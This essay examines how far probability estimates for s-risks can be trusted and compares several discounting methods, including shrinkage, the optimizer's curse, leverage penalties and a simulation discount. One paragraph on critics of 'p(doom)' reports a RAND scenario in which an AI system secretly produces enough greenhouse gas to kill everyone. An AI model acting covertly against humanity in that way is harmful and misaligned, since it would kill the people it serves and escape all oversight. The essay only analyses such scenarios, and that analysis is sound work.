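Superforecasters earned their reputation by making short-term forecasts. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. This is a large advantage, but s-risks may be centuries away.

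Longer records are rare. Open Philanthropy notes that old long-range forecasts are often too vague to score, and that the data needed to check them may no longer exist. The best exception is a study in which Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked how likely borders were to change. After the 25 years had passed, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

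They used the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On nuclear weapons, specialists averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The specialists also beat a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 and 0.092), and accuracy fell about 2.5 times as fast over longer horizons as it did on nuclear weapons. So expertise can help over 25 years, but only on some subjects, and the forecasters could not easily have known which.

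Tetlock and his colleagues chose these questions to give people a fair chance. Borders and nuclear arsenals change slowly, many of the causes are known, and the events were neither very common nor extremely rare. Among the countries they asked about, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions had come true after 25 years. Questions about s-risks have none of these advantages. The forecasters also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points and round anything close to zero down to zero, and as a result 65% of all their answers were zero. A probability of 0.0009 would have been rounded to zero, so the study cannot show whether anyone can distinguish 0.0009 from one in a billion.

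The study's introduction also notes that people tend to underestimate how quickly yearly risks accumulate over long periods. A 1% risk each year adds up to 63% over a century if the years are independent. Someone who is rightly confident that no s-risk will begin this year may be just as confident about the next thousand years, when even a yearly chance of one in 10,000 would add up to about 10%.

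### Whether such numbers should guide policy

In 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They say a probability can come from similar past cases, as in insurance, from a tested theory, as when astronomers calculate an asteroid's path, or, when neither is possible, from subjective judgment. They think only subjective judgment is available for extinction caused by AI. They recommend that governments choose policies that are worthwhile whether the risk is large or negligible.

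They also doubt that a good record on ordinary questions is evidence of skill with rare events, because the Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in very small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of a thousand events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. The forecaster has overestimated each probability by a factor of 10,000, but the penalty is only 0.0001 per question, far below the 0.034 that Tetlock's nuclear specialists scored.

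The argument is at least as strong against probability estimates for s-risks, since there are no confirmed cases of suffering software from which to estimate a frequency and no accepted theory of consciousness from which to calculate a probability.

Two long-standing critics of environmental alarm made a related complaint in Breakthrough Journal in November 2026. They accept that AI poses serious dangers, mostly because people will misuse it, but they distrust talk of "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI will end in disaster. They want each number to come with the pathway to disaster behind it and the assumptions that pathway depends on. Their example is a 2025 study of extinction scenarios by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. By their account, RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because too few warheads exist, but found it plausible that an AI system could secretly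 produce enough potent greenhouse gas to kill everyone. They ask why a system able to take over that much industry could not also build more warheads.

The inconsistency the two critics describe does not show that either scenario is improbable, but s-risk scenarios could have the same flaw. An author who supposes that an AI system could fill the galaxy with computers should give a reason for supposing that it could not do its work without making those computers suffer. The critics say they have no special expertise in AI. They also give little credence to claims that AI is close to consciousness, and they find that new risks usually resemble old ones. If they are right, the more familiar s-risk pathways, such as factory farming and permanent dictatorship, would deserve more attention than digital minds.

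In reply to the charge of unreliability, *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that anyone who manages risks has to work with contested, imprecise probabilities drawn from expert judgment, because doing nothing is also a choice and may be the wrong one. Its example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. The engineer Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues had warned that it was unsafe to launch, though they had no large set of trials from which to calculate the risk either.

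This is a good answer when every reasonable estimate favours the same action. If the chance of an explosion might be 1% or 20%, the launch should wait either way. A range from 1% to one in a billion gives much less guidance about s-risks, unless one also accepts multiplying by 10^20. *Big Bang, Low Bar* rejects the comparison with Pascal's mugging because the probabilities claimed for AI disaster are far from tiny. Proponents who think the worst s-risks are very unlikely cannot use that reply.

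Unreliability also counts against very low estimates. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when an expert calculates a probability, the result holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Suppose a critic calculates that an s-risk has a probability of one in a billion and is 99% sure of the reasoning. If the reasoning is flawed, suppose the probability is one in a thousand. The overall figure is then

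0.99 × 10^-9 + 0.01 × 10^-3 ≈ 10^-5,

which is 10,000 times the calculated one. A similar doubt barely affects a larger estimate. If the case for 0.0009 had a 10% chance of being worthless, and the true probability was then zero, the figure would fall only to 0.00081. Vinding's product of 0.00000004 for self-improving AI is low enough to be vulnerable in this way. But the one in a thousand is itself a guess, and someone who thinks it should be one in a hundred million would end up close to the critic's original figure.

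### What the underestimates of AI progress show

Forecasters outside the tournament have also expected too little of AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Even Todd, whose forecasts were bolder than most, expected AI to score only 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. AI reached 94% by September. In December 2024, the median answer among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. As late as that summer, according to Alexander (2026)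 in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one in 2026.

Some forecasts have been accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40% against an actual 40.7%) and about 13 percentage points too low on a test of simple computer tasks. Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment so far. Some experts told Alexander that there may be no special problem with forecasting AI. Many of the misses also share a cause, since anyone who failed to expect the faster trend after 2024 was bound to be wrong on several tests at once. This makes them weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of unrelated misses would be.

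Still, the errors were large and mostly in one direction, which is a reason to distrust anyone who dismisses s-risks because powerful AI is too far away. The tournament's low figures also depend partly on when forecasters expected AGI. Among the superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%, but it was 1% if they assumed AGI would arrive by 2070. On the same assumption, the experts' median rose from 2% to 6%. Expecting AGI sooner would make the superforecasters more worried, but the experts' median would still be six times theirs, because the two groups also disagree about what such systems would do.

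In the five-premise example, faster progress most directly supports the second premise, that people or AI systems make very many digital minds. Doubling that credence from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the product to 0.0018. The fifth premise, that the suffering spreads beyond Earth, requires factories and rockets as well as software, and the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about heavy industry. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The forecasters' underestimates of progress on mathematics tests are therefore a poor reason to double one's credence in space settlement too.

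The other premises are about suffering and how people respond to it. A system that proves theorems decades earlier than predicted may feel nothing, and its success does not show whether anyone would protect it if it did suffer.

AI systems may eventually produce better estimates than people. One won a major forecasting contest in September 2026, and Alexander reports that the best now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions. They have been weaker at conditional questions, and every premise after the first in a chain is conditional on the earlier ones. Forecasters who misjudge a mathematics test can find out within a year and adjust, but no forecaster, human or AI, has ever had such feedback on whether a computer suffers.

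## Ways to discount the estimate

A forecaster who gets no feedback can still correct an estimate for the ways such estimates tend to go wrong. Several writers have proposed formulas for this, and their results differ by many orders of magnitude. These formulas are more informative than ignoring every probability below a threshold, which either leaves an estimate unchanged or discards it.

The methods are easier to compare when applied to a single figure. In the five-premise example, one career spent on s-risks prevented an expected 1.8 × 10^13 suffering lives, on the invented assumption that 50 people could together cut the probability of 0.0009 by one per cent of its value. If an ordinary charitable career prevents 1,000 such lives, then by this estimate a career on s-risks does roughly 10^10 times as much good.

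### Shrinkage towards a prior

Shrinkage moves an estimate towards what one expected beforehand, and moves it further the less reliable the estimate is. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for it in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He complained that people who take expected value estimates literally give a wild guess as much weight as solid evidence. Suppose that someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives. If they take that guess literally, they should let the child drown and fund the research instead.

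The beer-ranking website BeerAdvocate avoided this mistake by treating every beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, 3.66 out of 5. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scored 3.97, and one with a hundred scored 4.88.

Nobody can count reviews for a charity or an s-risk, so Karnofsky used measures of spread instead. The forecaster needs a prior with a centre and a standard deviation, and an estimate with a standard deviation for its likely error. If both are bell curves, the adjusted centre is their average, weighted by the inverse of each variance (the square of the standard deviation). Dario Amodei, who now heads the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics. For a prior centred on zero, the formula becomes

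adjusted centre = estimate / (1 + (error / prior spread)²).

To apply this to the s-risk career, we can measure its good in orders of magnitude, with zero meaning as much good as an ordinary career. Let the prior be centred on zero with a standard deviation of one. The estimate is ten, and its error has a standard deviation of five. The adjusted centre is 10/26, or 0.38, so the median is 10^0.38, or about 2.4 times the good of an ordinary career. The adjusted standard deviation is 0.98, which gives a mean of about 31 times. The prior alone had a mean of about 14 times, because a lognormal distribution has a mean above its median. An estimate of ten billion times the good of an ordinary career therefore only about doubles the mean.

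The size of the error makes an enormous difference:

| Error in the estimate (orders of magnitude) | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 million | 170 million |
| 1 | 100,000 | 380,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 830 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 31 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 17 |

Forecasters have no record on questions like these, so an error of five is itself a guess.

Karnofsky contrasts shrinkage with the common, cautious-sounding claim that an argument's expected value is still huge even if it has a 99.99% chance of being wrong. Here that discount would leave a factor of 10^6. But the discount is the same however extravagant the claim, so anyone can overcome it by claiming more. His own example uses ordinary units rather than orders of magnitude and assumes that the error is as large as the claim, X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which falls as X grows beyond 1, so in this model a stranger who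 threatens a hundred people deserves less attention than one who threatens a single person.

The weak point is the prior. David Barry, a reader of the post, started from a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this figure came from the best 5% of such charities. A typical charity would spend $4,500 to save a life if costs per life across the middle 95% of charities spanned four orders of magnitude, but only $260 if they spanned one.

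The shape of the prior matters too. A bell curve with a standard deviation of one assigns a probability below one in 10^23 to a factor of 10^10 or more, so hardly any evidence could establish such a factor. If the forecaster instead has a credence of 99% in this curve and 1% in a wider one, also centred on zero, the combined prior has a heavier tail.

| Standard deviation of the wider curve | Adjusted median | Adjusted mean |
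|---|---|---|
| No wider curve | 2.4 | 31 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2,600 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 250 million |

A one per cent doubt about the prior can thus raise the mean by a factor of eight million while barely moving the median. Toby Ord objected in a comment on GiveWell's post that the bell curve is the wrong prior for Pascal's mugging, even on a logarithmic scale. Karnofsky replied that it was a better approximation than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument did not depend on it. His general point that unreliable estimates deserve less weight still holds if the prior has a heavier tail, but the mean no longer stays at a reassuring 31.

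The result also depends on which quantity the forecaster shrinks. The example's 9 × 10^16 expected suffering lives are about 45,000 times the number of land animals that farms have killed since 1970. If the prior is that the s-risk is about as large as the number of animals killed, and the spreads are the same as before, the mean falls to 4 × 10^13 lives. One career's share of the reduction, 0.02% of the total, is then 8 × 10^9 lives, whereas shrinking the career's effect directly gives 31,000. Karnofsky thought that people could rarely make the adjustment formally, and he put more trust in conclusions that several unrelated lines of evidence support.

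### Choosing the largest of many estimates

Unreliable estimates also mislead people who compare many causes and pick the one that looks best. Even if each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the largest is probably too high, because overestimated causes are more likely to rank first. Suppose thirty causes are equally good, and each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude. The largest estimate will on average be about ten orders of magnitude too high. Selection alone could therefore produce the whole claimed advantage of the s-risk career.

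Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the person choosing has expected too much, but has not necessarily chosen badly. He compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the lowest bidder for a building contract has probably underestimated the cost and will lose money on the job.

Picking the option with the highest estimate works less well when some estimates are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a charity evaluator choosing among thirty programmes. Their true effects all came from one distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per million dollars. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for fifteen well-studied programmes and 200 for fifteen speculative ones. A speculative programme had the highest estimate 93%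 of the time, and was usually the wrong choice. Always picking the well-studied programme with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as picking the highest estimate overall.

The remedy is the shrinkage formula, which multiplies the well-studied estimates by 1/(1 + 0.5²), or 0.8, and the speculative ones by 1/(1 + 2²), or 0.2. With this correction, the evaluator picked a well-studied programme in 90% of cases and chose correctly in 75%.

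Proponents can fairly object that titotal gave both groups the same spread of true effects. If the true effects of the speculative programmes had a standard deviation of 400, their estimates should be multiplied by the same factor of 0.8. Causes that affect the distant future may well differ in importance far more than health charities do. But nobody has measured that spread, and the available estimates mix true differences with errors. Errors that all the estimates share also distort the ranking less. If every cause concerned with the distant future relies on the same inflated population figure, all of them will look too important, but their order may be right.

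### Penalising claims of influence

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a discount that depends on how much influence a person claims to have. If 10^20 people exist, very few of them can decide the fate of all the others, so anyone who seems to be in that position is probably mistaken. Tomasik (2016) traces how Hanson's suggestion became a popular answer to Pascal's mugging in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*.

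The simplest form of this discount sets the probability that a person can really help N others at k/N, where k is a constant. The expected number helped is then N × k/N = k, however large N is. If k is 1,000, a career on s-risks prevents an expected 1,000 suffering lives, the same as an ordinary career, whether the scenario contains 10^20 lives or 10^30.

Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty and argues in *Pascal's Muggle* that it can make people ignore overwhelming evidence. In his example, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100), for five dollars. A listener who applies the penalty gives the offer about a one in a googolplex chance of being real. The stranger then snaps his fingers, and a giant silhouette appears in the sky. The listener must still believe the offer is bogus, because no experience could be strong enough evidence to overcome those odds.

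With 10^20 lives the problem is less severe. The penalised probability is 10^-17, and twelve independent pieces of evidence, each thirty times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, would overcome it. Nobody has evidence of that quality about what a career on s-risks would achieve. The choice of k/N is also hard to justify. The few astronomers who search for dangerous asteroids could plausibly protect everyone alive, but under the penalty they would have to doubt this before looking at the evidence.

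### Tomasik's simulation discount

Tomasik, whose 2011 essay began the discussion of s-risks, proposed a discount with a similar effect but a specific reason. Advanced civilisations might simulate planets at Earth's current stage, and the inhabitants could not tell that they were simulated. Most such simulations would probably be short, because a long one would need far more computing power. People in a short simulation can relieve the suffering around them, but their work to improve the distant future achieves nothing because the simulation will end first.

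Let E be the amount of experience on Earth in the next century or two, N the amount that a civilisation like ours goes on to create, and F the fraction of N that consists of simulations of planets like present-day Earth. For every E of real experience there is NF of simulated experience, so the chance of being on the real Earth is E/(E + NF). Two more factors enter the comparison. T is how much more it matters to influence a unit of future experience, which may be more intense, and D is a discount for how hard the distant future is to influence. The value of working on the far future, divided by the value of helping now, is

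E/(E + NF) × NTD/E = TD/(E/N + F).

If F is zero, this ratio grows without limit as the future gets larger. If F is above zero, it can never exceed TD/F.

Tomasik sets T at 10^4, assuming that 0.01% of future experience could be 10^8 times as intense as ordinary experience. He sets D at 10^-3, partly because later generations may undo what people do now, and F at 10^-6. These values give a ratio of 10^7, so working on the far future still looks ten million times as valuable. The ratio would be 10^31 if there were no simulations and N were 10^30 times E.

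The value of F is little more than a guess. Tomasik says that simulations might take up nearly all future computing or less than 10^-15 of it, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 10 to 10^16. The discount also assumes that simulated people are conscious, because otherwise no one could be one of them. If digital minds cannot have experiences, the discount no longer applies, but the five-premise scenario also fails.

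A sceptic could also object that simulations like these probably don't exist. Someone with a 1% credence in them would expect the discount to reduce the value of far-future work by at most 1%. Tomasik replies that people should think of themselves as all their exact copies at once, since every copy makes the same decision. If there are vast numbers of simulated copies, one decision to help now relieves suffering in all of their simulations, which is worth a great deal even at 1% credence. The strength of the discount therefore depends on accepting an unusual view of what one's choices bring about.

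In the running example, suppose civilisations go on to create an average of 10^20 lives each, happy or not, and one in a million of these is a simulated life on a planet like present-day Earth. That makes 10^14 simulated lives. Farms on the real Earth would kill about 7 × 10^12 land animals over the next century at the 2020 rate. If E consisted only of these animals, the chance of being on the real Earth would be 6.5%, and the effect of one career would drop from 1.8 × 10^13 to 1.2 × 10^12. Counting wild animals too would weaken the discount. The discount is mild because 10^20 is small by the standards of space settlement. With 10^30 lives, it would divide the effect by more than 10^11.

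### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Physicists had to consider how far to trust a tiny probability when a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared that it would create a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into the same material. One team inferred from the rate of exploding stars that the chance of this over ten years was below 2 × 10^-8, and called the experiment safe.

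Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplied this limit by the world's population of six billion to get 120 expected deaths, and doubted that anyone would have authorised a collider that was certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious limit from a second team corresponded to 60,000 expected deaths. After Kent's criticism, that team withdrew its claim that such limits were reassuring by themselves, though it still considered the theoretical case for safety compelling. Kent also noted that British rules on nuclear waste cap the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people at one in a million. By that standard, the yearly risk of killing everyone would have to be below about 10^-15.

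Kent points out that an upper limit is not an estimate, since the true risk at Brookhaven could have been zero. Likewise, showing that nobody can rule out a 0.001 probability of an s-risk does not show that the probability is 0.001.

Even the limit could be wrong if the argument behind it is flawed, a doubt that Ord and colleagues express as a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

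P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

In the main example, the reported risk of catastrophe is one in a billion. If that estimate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall risk rises to about one in a million.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. By one estimate, journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. One safety argument for the Brookhaven collider needed about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Five years after the collider started running, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. People can observe only a history in which the Earth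 survived, so its survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests a chance of one in ten or one in a hundred that the safety assessment for a later collider at CERN was wrong.

Experts on this subject make such errors too. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who named the optimizer's curse in 2006, reported in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) that a mistake in their simulation had made some of the published figures wrong, though the overall pattern held.

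The next table applies the formula to three estimates of an s-risk. In each case, the probability is assumed to be 10^-5 if the argument is flawed.

| Estimate | Chance that the argument is flawed | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|---|
| A confident proponent's 0.9 | 50% | 0.45 |
| The five-premise example's 0.0009 | 50% | 0.00046 |
| A critic's 10^-12 | 1% | 10^-7 |

The adjustment narrows the gap between the five-premise example's estimate and the critic's from a factor of 900 million to about 4,600. However, if the assumed value were 10^-10 instead of 10^-5, the adjustment would only double the critic's estimate.

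Critics can defend a very low figure with several independent arguments. If a critic had three, each with a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a million, and the adjusted probability would be about 10^-11. This calculation holds only if the arguments don't share an assumption, such as that computers cannot feel anything.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that holding the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world. They accept that their own argument might be wrong, but note that even a 90% chance of this would leave a risk estimated at one in a billion at about 10^-7.

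Karnofsky objected to this last step because 90% doubt about an argument sounds pessimistic but divides its effect by only ten. He and Ord disagree about whether the size of a claim is itself a reason to doubt it. Forecasters using Ord's formula judge how likely the argument is to be flawed, and they can give the same answer for 10^20 lives as for 10^30. Karnofsky's narrow prior discounts a more extreme claim more heavily, even if its error is the same.

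### When the direction is unknown

The discounts so far reduce the benefit of working on s-risks but leave it positive. A more basic doubt, already raised about a single week of research, is whether the work helps at all. Research on how to recognise suffering in software might help developers prevent it, but it might also make people more comfortable creating digital minds.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves discussed this problem in 2016 as "cluelessness". Any action has countless unforeseeable effects, and helping someone across the road could change who is born centuries later. Greaves thinks such effects can be ignored because there is no more reason to expect them to be bad than good, so they cancel out in expectation. She is more worried about cases where there are serious reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, and work on s-risks seems to be such a case.

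In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that people cannot assign probabilities to many of the futures their actions could affect, because they have not thought of them. He also sees no good reason to trust an intuition that an action is beneficial overall, since the intuition may leave out whatever matters most. DiGiovanni, who also wrote a guide to reducing s-risks, represents the remaining uncertainty as a range of expected values. He concludes that these ranges do not favour one strategy over another for people who care impartially about all consequences.

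Tomasik guesses that on many questions about the far future, his chance of doing good rather than harm is about 53%. If the good and the harm would be equally large, the expected benefit is 53% minus 47%, or 6% of the full effect. For the one career in the running example, that is 1.1 × 10^12 suffering lives prevented. But if 48% seems just as reasonable as 53%, the expected result ranges from 1.1 × 10^12 suffering lives prevented to 7 × 10^11 added. Shrinking both ends of this range by the same factor brings them closer to zero but doesn't change their signs.

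One reply is that people have to choose, so they should act on the most plausible number in the range. The middle of this range is 50.5%, which favours the research. But someone whose range ran from 47% to 52% would oppose it, because the middle would be 49.5%, and neither person has evidence for a difference of one percentage point. Another reply is that the effects nobody has thought of cancel out, as Greaves says unforeseeable effects do. This requires an exact balance. Discovering a new consequence of an action teaches people something about the kind of consequence they had been missing, and it is often unclear which way that should move their expectations.

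The argument also applies to work against human extinction, and even to saving lives today if one counts every consequence for the distant future. A critic who uses it against s-risk research therefore needs another reason to prefer those causes, such as a special duty to people who are suffering now.

### The discounts compared

The table collects the results for one career. It leaves out the doubt about direction, which gives no single number.

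| Discount | Expected suffering lives prevented by one career |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| 50% chance that the argument is flawed | 9 × 10^12 |
| Simulation discount | 1.2 × 10^12 |
| Shrinkage, with a 1% credence in a prior spread of three | 2.5 × 10^11 |
| Shrinkage, with a 1% credence in a prior spread of two | 2.6 million |
| Shrinkage with the narrow prior | 31,000 |
| Leverage penalty | 1,000 |

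The highest discounted figure is nine billion times the lowest. The case for working on s-risks still holds by a wide margin after a discount for the possibility that the argument is flawed. The leverage penalty removes its whole advantage, because a penalty of k/N is based on the assumption that nobody has unusual influence. Between these extremes, the result depends mostly on how much credence a forecaster gives to a single action having enormous effects. Critics who use the narrow prior should explain why even a 1% credence in a wider one would be too much. With that 1%, though, almost all of the expected benefit comes from the wider prior, which its proponents should acknowledge.

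### A working procedure

A forecaster who wants to estimate an s-risk, or the value of working on one, could proceed as follows.

1. **State the premises.** Write down every claim that the scenario needs, and estimate each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Remove any that the scenario could do without.

2. **Give ranges.** Choose a range for each probability and for the size of the outcome before multiplying anything. It is harder to adjust the ranges to get a preferred answer if the answer is still unknown.

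3. **Model what the premises share.** Suppose again that the future is equally likely to be callous or caring. In a callous future, many digital minds suffer severely with a probability of 0.5, and nobody stops it with a probability of 0.35. In a caring one, the figures are 0.1 and 0.05. The averages are 0.3 and 0.2, as in the five-premise example, but the probability of both together is 0.09 rather than 0.06. This would raise the final product from 0.0009 to 0.00135.

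4. **Report the median beside the mean.** With a lognormal 90% range of ten orders of magnitude, the mean was 40 billion times the median, which readers cannot tell from the mean alone. They should also know that the scenario has a probability of only 0.0009, so the median number of suffering lives over all futures is zero.

5. **Name what would change the number.** For each premise, describe an observation that would raise or lower the credence, and say by how much. If no likely observation in the next ten years would change the result by even a factor of two, say that as well.

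6. **Discount once for each doubt.** Next to every discount, write the doubt that it covers. Shrinkage already corrects for the optimizer's curse, so a forecaster who has shrunk an estimate should not correct for the curse again. titotal gives a real case. GiveWell multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13, because the main evidence is a single experiment that may have been lucky. A further correction for lucky results would penalise the programmes twice. Shrinkage and the leverage penalty also overlap, since both express doubt that one person could do so much good. Shrinkage with the narrow prior cuts the career's effect to 31,000 lives. Multiplying this by the leverage penalty's reduction, from 1.8 × 10^13 to 1,000, would leave about two millionths of a life, far less than anyone expects from an ordinary career.
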